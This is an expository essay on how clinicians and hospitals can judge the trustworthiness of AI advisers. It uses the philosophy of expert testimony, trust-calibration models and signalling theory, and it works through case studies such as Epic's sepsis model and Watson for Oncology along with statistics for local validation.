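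Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since certifiers award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers consider basic. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are a regulator's approval, a certification label and the developer's name. But a credential is evidence of competence at the time of the award. Grundmann's chapter *Experts* gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. An AI system can change much faster than a scientist, because an update can replace the certified model overnight without changing the product's name or label.

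Goldman illustrates why interests matter with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study with a favourable result, though it doesn't prove that the companies distorted their results, since they may have chosen to study more promising drugs. An AI system has no financial interest of its own, but its developer is selling a product and is often the source of the accuracy figures.

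Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Laypeople seem unable to check an expert's answers, but he points out that an answer they can't check at one time can be obvious to them later. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a laboratory report can later show whether an AI was right about a lump.

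An AI's track record is easier to check than a human expert's. A hospital can run one version of a system on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, a test that no radiologist would have time to take. But Grundmann warns that track records are useful to laypeople only in some fields. Philosophers and historians make few predictions, and many scientific predictions are confirmed only by laboratory results that laypeople can't interpret.

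### When several AI systems agree

Getting a second opinion from another AI takes seconds, so agreement is the easiest of the five sources to collect. Its value depends on whether the second system would have caught the first one's mistakes.

Goldman proves this with a short calculation. Let X mean that one system classifies a lump as cancer, and Y that a second system does. The strength of the evidence from both together is how much more likely this double result is if the lump is cancerous than if it is harmless:

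[P(X if cancer) ÷ P(X if harmless)] × [P(Y if X and cancer) ÷ P(Y if X and harmless)]

The left-hand bracket is the evidence from the first system alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the second adds. If the second system is as likely to repeat the first one's mistakes as its correct answers, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each is as reliable as he is.

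For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 lumps are cancerous. The first AI classifies 270 of the cancerous lumps as cancer, along with 70 of the 700 harmless ones, so when it classifies a lump as cancer, it is right 79% of the time. The table shows how much a second, equally accurate AI adds when it also classifies a lump as cancer.

| Second AI | Agrees on the 270 real cancers | Agrees on the 70 false alarms | Chance of cancer when both agree |
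|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Shares many of its errors | 260 | 40 | 87% |
| Makes independent errors | 243 | 7 | 97% |

Different companies' models probably share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests this is because the models learned from much of the same public internet text, developed similar habits from similar training on human feedback, and have similar designs.

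These correlations are weaker evidence of copying than they look. An error here is the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so two forecasters who both gave a 50% chance to an event that happened have identical errors, even if they never used the same data. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, which would affect the results on those questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general point, that a claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one should have expected. The simplest baseline for two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on yes-or-no questions is

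expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent. But if half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model is independently right 60% of the time on the other half, they agree on 76% of the questions. Neither model has copied anything; they agree more often because some questions are harder than others.

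Even with this explanation, the models' agreement is weaker evidence for the doctor. In the example, the models are both wrong on the same 8% of questions, twice as many as the simple baseline implies. A lump that is hard to classify can mislead two unrelated systems, so unless the doctor can recognise the hard cases, agreement deserves less weight whatever the cause of the shared errors.

Several models can also be equally accurate overall and still make conflicting predictions about the same person. Earlier research, summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), found that such models can be built for many tasks. A doctor who consults only one of them can't tell when another, just as accurate on average, would have given the patient the opposite answer.

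### Whether judging experts takes expertise

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that laypeople would need expertise to use Goldman's criteria in the way he intends. A well-prepared debater will impress a lay audience more than an expert who isn't skilled at debate. Laypeople can't judge whether a consensus is independent enough to count without knowing how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which differs between, say, glaciology and computational linguistics. They could ask people who can judge expertise, but they would then need a way to choose those people. Interests are no easier to assess, since climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of having financial motives too.

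Even a track record can be hard to interpret. Levy points out that drivers can tell whether their new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if an AI recommends a drug and the patient recovers, the recovery doesn't show that the patient needed the drug. Levy thinks he can easily tell when ChatGPT breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all, but this is little help in medicine, where the dangerous errors look plausible.

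Levy compares laypeople who judge between experts to "epistemic trespassers", a term philosophers already used for experts who settle questions outside their own field. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for instance, usually isn't competent to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. He argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, laypeople must be at least as unreliable.

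He accepts that people use the criteria and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he claims that the criteria only extend trust people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor's view of the climate, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust their experts by the same reasoning. On this view, a doctor who trusts an AI system because a regulator approved it is extending trust in the regulator, and the approval will be a good guide only if the regulator deserves that trust.

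Goldman's partial answer is that if laypeople can verify a few experts by their records, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend, so not all trust has to rest on earlier trust. Levy responds that disputes rarely last when the records are easy to read, so the criterion is least useful in lasting disputes, where people most need it.

Levy's objection is fair for long public controversies such as the one over climate change. But a hospital choosing an AI system often lacks a record of the system's accuracy only because nobody has compiled one. Comparing the system's answers with laboratory reports takes some skill in sampling and statistics, but it doesn't require anyone to read scans better than the AI. The objection therefore has much less force for questions whose answers someone can later confirm than for choices on which experts can't agree.

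Grundmann concedes part of the objection, since agreement among experts is useful only to people who already know who the experts are. He proposes using the institution of science to identify them. When science works properly, it selects its members through training, open competition and critical scrutiny, so laypeople can treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow their consensus. They should stop if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that fraud or the exclusion of dissenting views has corrupted the process. Levy could reply that this still requires trust in an institution and won't persuade anyone who distrusts science. Grundmann's solution is also harder to apply to AI, because a developer can put a chatbot online without any comparable selection.

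### Four conditions for an accurate judgement

While the philosophers ask whether laypeople's trust is justified, psychologists have asked what has to happen for it to be accurate. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adapts theories of how people judge one another's personalities. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from signs such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. Users likewise infer a system's trustworthiness from signals, which the paper calls cues. Its *Trustworthiness Assessment Model* sets out four conditions for judging trustworthiness accurately.

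- **Relevance.** The signal must be related to the quality that the user wants to know about. Performance on the task is highly relevant and the popularity of the brand less so. A human-like appearance may be irrelevant, since a developer can add one to any system.
- **Availability.** The user must be able to get the signal. The quality of the training data is relevant, but many developers don't disclose it.
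- **Detection.** The user must notice it. A doctor in a hurry may miss information about the training data if it is behind a faint link.
- **Use.** The user must interpret the signal correctly and give it the right weight. Laypeople tend to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests, and an error counts for more if it comes early in their use of a system.

A failure in any one condition is enough to make the judgement inaccurate, and the remedy depends on which condition failed. Teaching doctors to interpret accuracy figures may help them use signals better, but not if the developer never publishes the figures. Schlicker and colleagues therefore distinguish an accurate judgement from a *justified* one. A doctor may weigh all the available signals correctly and still overestimate the system because nobody disclosed its weakness, so it would be a mistake to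 blame the doctor for trusting it too much.

Trustworthiness in this model is broader than reliability, and it depends partly on the user. A novice might reasonably be satisfied with a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better than that might require 95%. A system can also perform differently for different people. In one of the paper's examples, a system classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90% accuracy, the system meets that standard only for the patient with light skin.

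People rely on second-hand signals, such as a certificate, a manager's speech in favour of a system or a colleague's recommendation, because they save the effort of assessing the system themselves. But whoever did assess it may have used different standards. A hospital that sees a "trustworthy AI" label may assume that the certifier checked what the hospital cares about. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend that such labels come with a summary of the standards behind them. A colleague's recommendation may also rest on very little evidence, and a user who hears the same recommendation from three people may not realise that two of them are repeating the third.

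Schlicker and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they don't test it with new data. It is mainly useful for distinguishing between failures that a general finding of "too much trust" would group together.

### Mental shortcuts

The fourth condition, correct use, is hard to meet when people have little time. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw on an older psychological theory that people process information in two ways. In *systematic* processing, they examine the content and reason about it. In *heuristic* processing, they rely on rules of thumb. People tend to fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the ability or the motivation to examine the content, and the paper collects several that may apply to AI:

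| Signal | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|
| Certificate from a regulator | An authority on the subject is probably right |
| Approval from many other users | If many people trust it, I can too |
| Output from a machine | Machines are more reliable than people |
| An explanation, whatever its content | A system that can explain itself must be capable |
| Numbers in an explanation | Numbers are a sign of an intelligent algorithm |

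Liao and Sundar cite a survey of about 2,500 people in the early 2000s, in which participants judging a website's credibility mentioned its "design look" more often than any other feature. The survey is old and did not concern AI, but it shows that people can also rely heavily on appearance, which has little to do with the quality of the information.

Rules of thumb can be reasonable, since nobody can examine everything. Relying on a regulator's certificate, for example, is sensible if the regulator tests systems thoroughly. Liao and Sundar object to unfounded rules, such as the idea that any system that gives explanations must be capable. They call a signal *warranted* if the developer uses it truthfully, it is relevant to the model's real qualities, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust.

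The last condition means a signal can be warranted for one group and not for another. Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary app called HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Its users include Eric, a patient with no medical training, and Jessie, a primary care doctor. Jessie can compare a suggested diagnosis with her own and judge whether the symptoms the app highlights support the suggestion. Eric can do neither, so he may trust the app because it is a machine, because it offers an explanation or because it confirms what he already suspected. But Jessie's ratings of the app's diagnoses are a good signal for Eric, because she can evaluate them.

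Professional training doesn't remove the need for shortcuts. Jessie is able to examine each suggestion, but she may not have time during a busy clinic. Like Eric, she isn't an expert on AI, so she may not know what counts as a good score on a technical measure of accuracy.

### The limit that weak signals set

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement as looking at the world through a lens made of signals. Schlicker and colleagues built their model partly on this *lens model*, which psychologists have also turned into an equation:

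r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

It could be applied, for example, to a doctor who rates the reliability of many AI systems after seeing the same set of signals for each, such as the brand, the design and the number of citations. A researcher who knows how reliable the systems really are would then fit two weighted sums of the signals, one to predict actual reliability and the other to predict the doctor's ratings.

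| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the doctor's ratings and actual reliability |
| Re | Correlation between actual reliability and the best prediction of it from the signals, which measures how informative the signals are together |
| Rs | Correlation between the doctor's ratings and the formula that predicts them, which measures how consistently the doctor uses the signals |
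| G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which measures how well the doctor's weights match the right ones |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is positive if the doctor picks up something useful that the formulas miss |

Suppose the signals are weak, with Re = 0.3. The doctor is very consistent (Rs = 0.9), gives every signal the ideal weight (G = 1) and has no other insight into the systems (C = 0). Then r = 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the ratings account for only about 7% (r²) of the variation in actual reliability. Even perfect consistency would raise r only to 0.30, because r cannot exceed Re when C is zero.

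Better signals help much more than better use of weak ones. If the hospital adds test results that raise Re to 0.8, a much less careful doctor with Rs = 0.6 and G = 0.7 reaches r = 0.34, which is higher than an ideal user of the weak signals could reach. A doctor can also do better by noticing something the formulas miss, such as that a certain brand is unreliable only when its system runs on old scanners. With the original weak signals and C = 0.3, r rises from 0.27 to about 0.39.

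The equation measures whether the doctor ranks systems correctly, but not whether trust is too high overall. A doctor who overestimates every system's accuracy by exactly 20 percentage points would still have a perfect correlation (r = 1). In Lee and See's terms, r is closer to a measure of resolution than of calibration.

### How polish loses its value

A signal can also become more or less informative over time. Suppose that half of all AI systems are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones have a polished interface. Among 1,000 systems, 400 good ones and 100 bad ones are polished, so a polished system has a 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, chance of being good. A buyer who is 80% confident that a polished system is good is well calibrated.

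Then templates and better software tools make polish cheap. Nearly every developer adds it, starting with those who already make good systems.

| Stage | Good systems with polish | Bad systems with polish | Chance that a polished system is good | Chance that an unpolished system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish is difficult | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Polish is getting easier | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
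| Polish is easy | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

At the intermediate stage, polish is a weaker reason to trust a system than before, but a lack of polish is a stronger reason to doubt it. By the last stage, a polished system is no more likely to be good than one chosen at random. A buyer who still trusts polish as much as before gives a polished system an 80% chance of being good, which is 30 percentage points too high. This habit also affects far more purchases than before, because 950 of the 1,000 systems are now polished. Of those, 475 are bad.

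Goldman's calculation about agreement uses the same principle, that evidence supports a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. At first, polish was four times as common among good systems as among bad ones, but by the end it was equally common in both and no longer indicated quality. Similarly, a follower's agreement adds no support to a guru's claim if the follower repeats the guru's mistakes as readily as his truths.

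The buyer can't easily notice the change, because the systems look the same as those that earned the trust. The buyer would notice only with direct evidence of how often polished systems turn out to be bad. Until then, a rule of thumb that came from real experience still feels reliable.

*Signalling theory* explains why some signals lose their value in this way and others keep it. Liao and Sundar take it from evolutionary psychology, which studies how animals and people display qualities that others can't observe directly. Because an individual can gain by exaggerating, a display remains reliable only if it is too hard to produce for those who lack the quality. For AI, this means a signal is informative only if it is harder for a bad system to produce than for a good one.

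A high price alone doesn't make polish informative. Suppose a developer earns an extra $500,000 if buyers believe its system is good, and polish costs every developer $100,000. Every developer then profits from buying polish, whereas at $600,000 none would. In both cases, buyers can't use polish to tell good systems from bad ones. Polish was informative at first only because something, such as a smaller budget or less skilled staff, made it harder for the developers of bad systems to achieve.

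Now suppose that buyers ask instead for a pass in an independent trial, which costs $200,000 per attempt. A good system passes 80% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. Both developers pay the same price per attempt, but the good system needs 1.25 attempts on average and the bad one needs 20. The average cost of getting a pass is therefore $250,000 for the good system, which is worth paying, and $4 million for the bad one, which isn't.

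Even this signal can fail. If a trial costs only $10,000, the developer of a bad system can repeat it until the system passes, at an expected cost of $200,000, and publish only the pass. The pass would then be informative only if buyers could also see how many attempts it took.

Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour "expensive" signals, such as thorough documentation, audits and certification by established review boards. They count any investment of time, money or infrastructure as an expense, which seems too broad. One expensive feature in their HealthChecker example lets users customise the app, but a rich company could add that to a bad model as easily as to a good one. They also warn that costly signals could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. A small developer with an excellent model might then look worse than a large one with a poor model.

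Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer on a similar problem in court. Brewer observed that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial legal systems. If coaching can give any witness a confident manner, jurors learn little from that manner.

Levy thinks improving the signals is more promising than teaching laypeople to judge them. He compares the problem to one that arose as societies became large and anonymous, and buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller personally. Governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to guarantee quality and creditworthiness, and he wants similar institutions to make reliable sources of information easier to recognise. He admits this will be difficult, partly because any government or company with the power to decide which sources look reliable would be tempted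 to abuse it.

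## Choosing a system: reputation, rankings, endorsements and local tests

For most doctors, the hospital chooses the AI adviser, often before anyone there has seen one of its recommendations. A bad choice affects every patient the system assesses. Hospitals often use the AI that comes with software they already have. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records system, according to ASTP, the US government's health technology office. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 78% of the hospitals with predictive models used models from their records system's supplier.

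### Trust before the first use

People can trust an AI system without using it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 about which providers they trusted most. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and the figure for Google's Gemini was 60%. For Claude, which fewer people know, the figure was 41% among non-users who had heard of it, but 76% among its users.

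The 54% and 60% are less impressive than they look. The survey covered eight platforms, and the average respondent knew of about six. Someone who ranked six platforms at random would put any given one in the top three half the time. Someone who put their own assistant first and ranked the other five at random would put any given one of those five in the top three 40% of the time. Zou also measured use only over the past month, so some of the "non-users" may have tried the product earlier.

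Zou works for Profound, a marketing software company. In the paper, trusting a provider mainly means expecting it to handle sensitive information responsibly. A person can trust Google with their data and still doubt its medical advice. A single survey also cannot show whether using Claude raised people's trust or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to use it.

Reputation may matter less to people who have their own experience with a system. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, about two thirds of whom used ChatGPT more than once a week. The students' trust depended most on how expert they thought ChatGPT was and how they judged its ethical risks, while its reputation had no statistically significant effect. With so few students, the survey could have missed a small effect. But a hospital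 choosing its first system has no such experience, so reputation probably matters most in that case.

A good reputation can be a fair guide. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Most knew that it came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for bird research, and believed in the app's integrity for that reason. They judged its accuracy mainly from experience, and most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. Kim and colleagues consider that estimate about right, partly because one of the developers said the app was around 90% accurate at identifying birds from good photos.

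The lab's name probably worked because the lab was famous for the skill the app needed. Fame for search engines or office software is much weaker evidence that a company can read scans. Even for the bird app, the evidence is partly circular, since the 90% figure came from the developer. Some users who knew little about birds admitted they couldn't have noticed a mistake. Others checked the app's answers against reference photos or asked more experienced birders, so they didn't have to depend on the name.

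### What a general ranking leaves out

An independent ranking is better evidence than a brand because it is based on measured performance. But a general ranking averages results over many tasks, and a hospital needs only a few of them. A model that scores 95% on three tests and 55% on a fourth averages 85% and ranks above a model that scores 80% on all four. If only the fourth test resembles the hospital's work, the lower-ranked model is the better choice.

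Rankings can also hide whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of them on which it guesses instead of declining to answer. Two equally famous developers could sell models with rates of, say, 59% and 4%, and a buyer who went by the developers' names would have no reason to expect the difference.

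An invented example with 1,000 questions shows why the difference matters. Model A knows more than Model B, but it guesses on 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, compared with only 4% for Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 500 |
| Wrong guesses | 177 (59% of 300) | 20 (4% of 500) |
| Admissions that it doesn't know | 123 | 480 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 80% | 96% |

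Model A ranks first by number of correct answers, with 200 more than Model B. A doctor who can check each answer in a minute may well prefer it for that reason. But Model B gives about a ninth as many wrong answers, so it would be the better choice for a doctor who has no time to check.

The hallucination rate isn't enough by itself either. On 1,000 questions, a model that knows 950 of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives about 30 wrong answers, while one that knows 500 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest gives 55. The buyer needs both accuracy and the hallucination rate, measured on questions like their own and at the setting they will use. The setting matters because a supplier may run a cheaper version of the model than the one at the top of the table. Rankings can also become less useful as developers tune models to win them.

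### What hospitals knew about Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

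Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. The model did worse in two county emergency departments in Texas, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

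In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained why Epic's figures differed from his team's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Epic's figures weren't false, but a hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" on the fact sheet could easily have thought they measured how well the model would spot sepsis before its doctors did.

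Adopters had little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of hospitals deployed the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Epic had developed it with data from three health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation, the Michigan researchers attributed its spread to loose regulation and how easily it fitted into the records system. The problem was slow to show up in use because a doctor sees alerts for one patient at a time and can't tell from them how many cases the model misses across the hospital.

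Some hospitals also had a financial reason to adopt Epic's algorithms. In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million to use them, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that it didn't charge for the sepsis model, and that its incentive programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily its own. It also pointed to customers' results, such as a 22% reduction in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health. Deaths can also fall because a hospital gives sepsis more attention, so such figures are weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

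Adoption by hundreds of hospitals is weaker evidence for the model than hundreds of separate judgements would be. Many of those hospitals had the same fact sheet, the same software and perhaps the same incentives, so their choices were closer to those of Goldman's guru and his followers than to independent opinions.

### One developer, five models and two versions

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 external studies of Epic's models. The gap between Epic's figures and the external results varies greatly by model, so the sepsis model doesn't show that Epic's figures are always too high.

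| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A buyer who trusted the developer's name would have been about right on the first model and far too optimistic on the last. Some of the gap may come from the choice of patients. Two of the three external studies of the end-of-life model covered only people with cancer, and it is harder to tell which of them will die sooner. The third study covered older adults in general and found 0.82. This is another reason an average from elsewhere may not apply. For the sepsis model, results at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

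Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and this time outside tests supported its figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it outperformed the first version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. A doctor who hears that "the Epic sepsis model" is good or bad therefore needs to ask which version is meant.

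Even a good AUROC doesn't show how likely an alert is to be right, which matters to doctors. Wong and colleagues set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC (0.92), and 20% of its alerts were right, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUROC was 0.85. A hospital that ranked the two sites by AUROC would have expected MetroHealth's alerts to be right more often. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, so the model had fewer chances there to raise a false alarm for each real case.

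### Watson for Oncology and New York City's chatbot

IBM's Watson system became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM later sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, trained it. Hospitals could rely on the reputations of Watson and the cancer centre, but they had little evidence of the product's effect on patients. In 2017 STAT reported that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors and patients. The available studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local cancer specialists, which doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

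In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and showed that the doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases. The documents don't establish how often bad recommendations occurred or whether any patient came to harm. But Memorial Sloan Kettering had earned its reputation by treating real patients, so that reputation gave hospitals little information about software trained on invented cases.

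In October 2023, New York City's government launched an AI chatbot for business owners under its own name on its official website, using Microsoft's AI services. The following March, the news site The Markup reported that some of the chatbot's answers would have led people to break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city.

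The city had called the chatbot a pilot and warned that it might produce incorrect answers. Such a general warning doesn't help a shopkeeper much, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers, and the chatbot's presence on the official website is a strong reason to believe both. The Markup's reporters found the errors by asking ordinary questions about well-known rules. City lawyers could have written a hundred such questions and checked the answers before the launch.

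### Certification labels

A certification label is supposed to spare buyers this work, but most experiments on labels test whether they raise trust, and the results conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels raised trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on programs that manage people's investments, also reviews mixed results. Security seals on shopping websites increased customers' trust in earlier research, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. In a 2020 survey, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser, so people may value labels more when asked about them than when they see one.

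*Formal verification for robo-advisors* also describes a proposed "tipping point" in trustworthiness, which might explain some of the conflict. A label raises trust in systems below that point but makes no further difference above it. If that is correct, labels raise trust most in the systems that people would otherwise doubt. Whether this helps or harms people depends on how well the certifier has tested those systems.

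These experiments measure the label's use but not its validity, so they don't show whether systems with a label are more reliable than systems without one. A hospital should therefore ask the certifier which version it tested, on which patients, and how many systems failed. If every applicant passes, the hospital can't use the label to tell good systems from bad ones.

### Testing a system on local cases

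A hospital can instead test the system directly by running it on the hospital's own cases and counting its errors. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run such models silently before using them in care. In the survey that Everson and colleagues analysed, 66% of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy on local data, and 53% had checked most or all for bias. About a third did neither check consistently and did not consistently monitor the models after launch. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the government's summary for the same year, puts accuracy checks at 82%. That figure may be higher because it includes hospitals that had checked only some of their models, and neither figure measures the quality of the checks.

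The first step is to define the cases and what counts as a right answer. These definitions can change the result more than the choice of system does. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England. The model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

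A system's measured accuracy also depends on whether the evaluation counts hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. When they took the highest score from the relevant period of each stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to what doctors experience, because they respond to alerts one at a time. A hospital should settle definitions like this before it sees any results, or it may drift towards the one that favours the system it already prefers.

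Next, the hospital draws a sample of recent local cases. It should take them at random or in sequence, because the cases doctors remember tend to be unusual. It should also exclude any cases the developer used for training. Dutta and colleagues, for example, trained the model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

Testing a system on a rare condition takes an extra step. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of 300 contains only about 9 cases. The hospital can instead draw 100 patients with sepsis and 300 without. Suppose the system catches 60 of the 100 and raises false alarms for 30 of the 300. In this sample, 60 of its 90 alerts are right, or 67%. But among 1,000 ordinary patients, 30 have sepsis and 970 don't, so the system would raise 18 true alerts and 97 false ones, and only 16% would be right. The hospital has to adjust the results to the real proportion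 of sepsis patients before it tells doctors how often an alert is right.

The people who decide the correct answers must not see the AI's answers, because a doctor who knows that the system suspected cancer may look at a doubtful scan differently. Two doctors can judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. A silent run, in which nobody treating the patients can see the system's answers, also prevents its alerts from affecting whether they are counted as correct. For example, one common definition of sepsis requires that doctors have ordered certain tests and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them brings the patient closer to meeting the definition. Wong and colleagues, who tested a model already in use, acknowledge that this may have inflated its measured accuracy, though sepsis rates at their sites didn't change noticeably after the model was introduced.

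During the silent run, the hospital should also record what its doctors decide without help, to work out how often the system is right when it and the doctors disagree.

The hospital then breaks the errors down by type of patient. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC under the definition used to train the model was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them, so the overall figure includes many easy cases. A ward using the model for inpatients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75. Age can make a similar difference. Among patients without sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues found false alarms in 32% of those over 69, compared with 9% of those aged 34 to 69.

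Errors also differ in severity. Two systems may each be right in 90 of 100 cases, but one may raise ten false alarms that a second scan would correct, while the other misses ten cancers. It helps to agree in advance on a few grades of harm and report the errors in each grade separately, because an average can hide one disastrous error among many harmless ones.

### How many cases are enough

A test on a limited number of cases gives only an estimate. If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, its accuracy on all such cases could plausibly be as low as 83% or as high as 94%. This range is the 95% confidence interval. A method that produces such intervals will include the true figure about 95% of the time. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of cases n and z = 1.96:

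[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval shrinks slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Right answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The first row shows the problem with small subgroups. A test on 100 patients may include only 20 with very small lumps, and a system that gets 18 of those right could still have a true failure rate of almost a third on such lumps. If a subgroup matters, the hospital should choose the number of cases for that subgroup as well as for the whole test.

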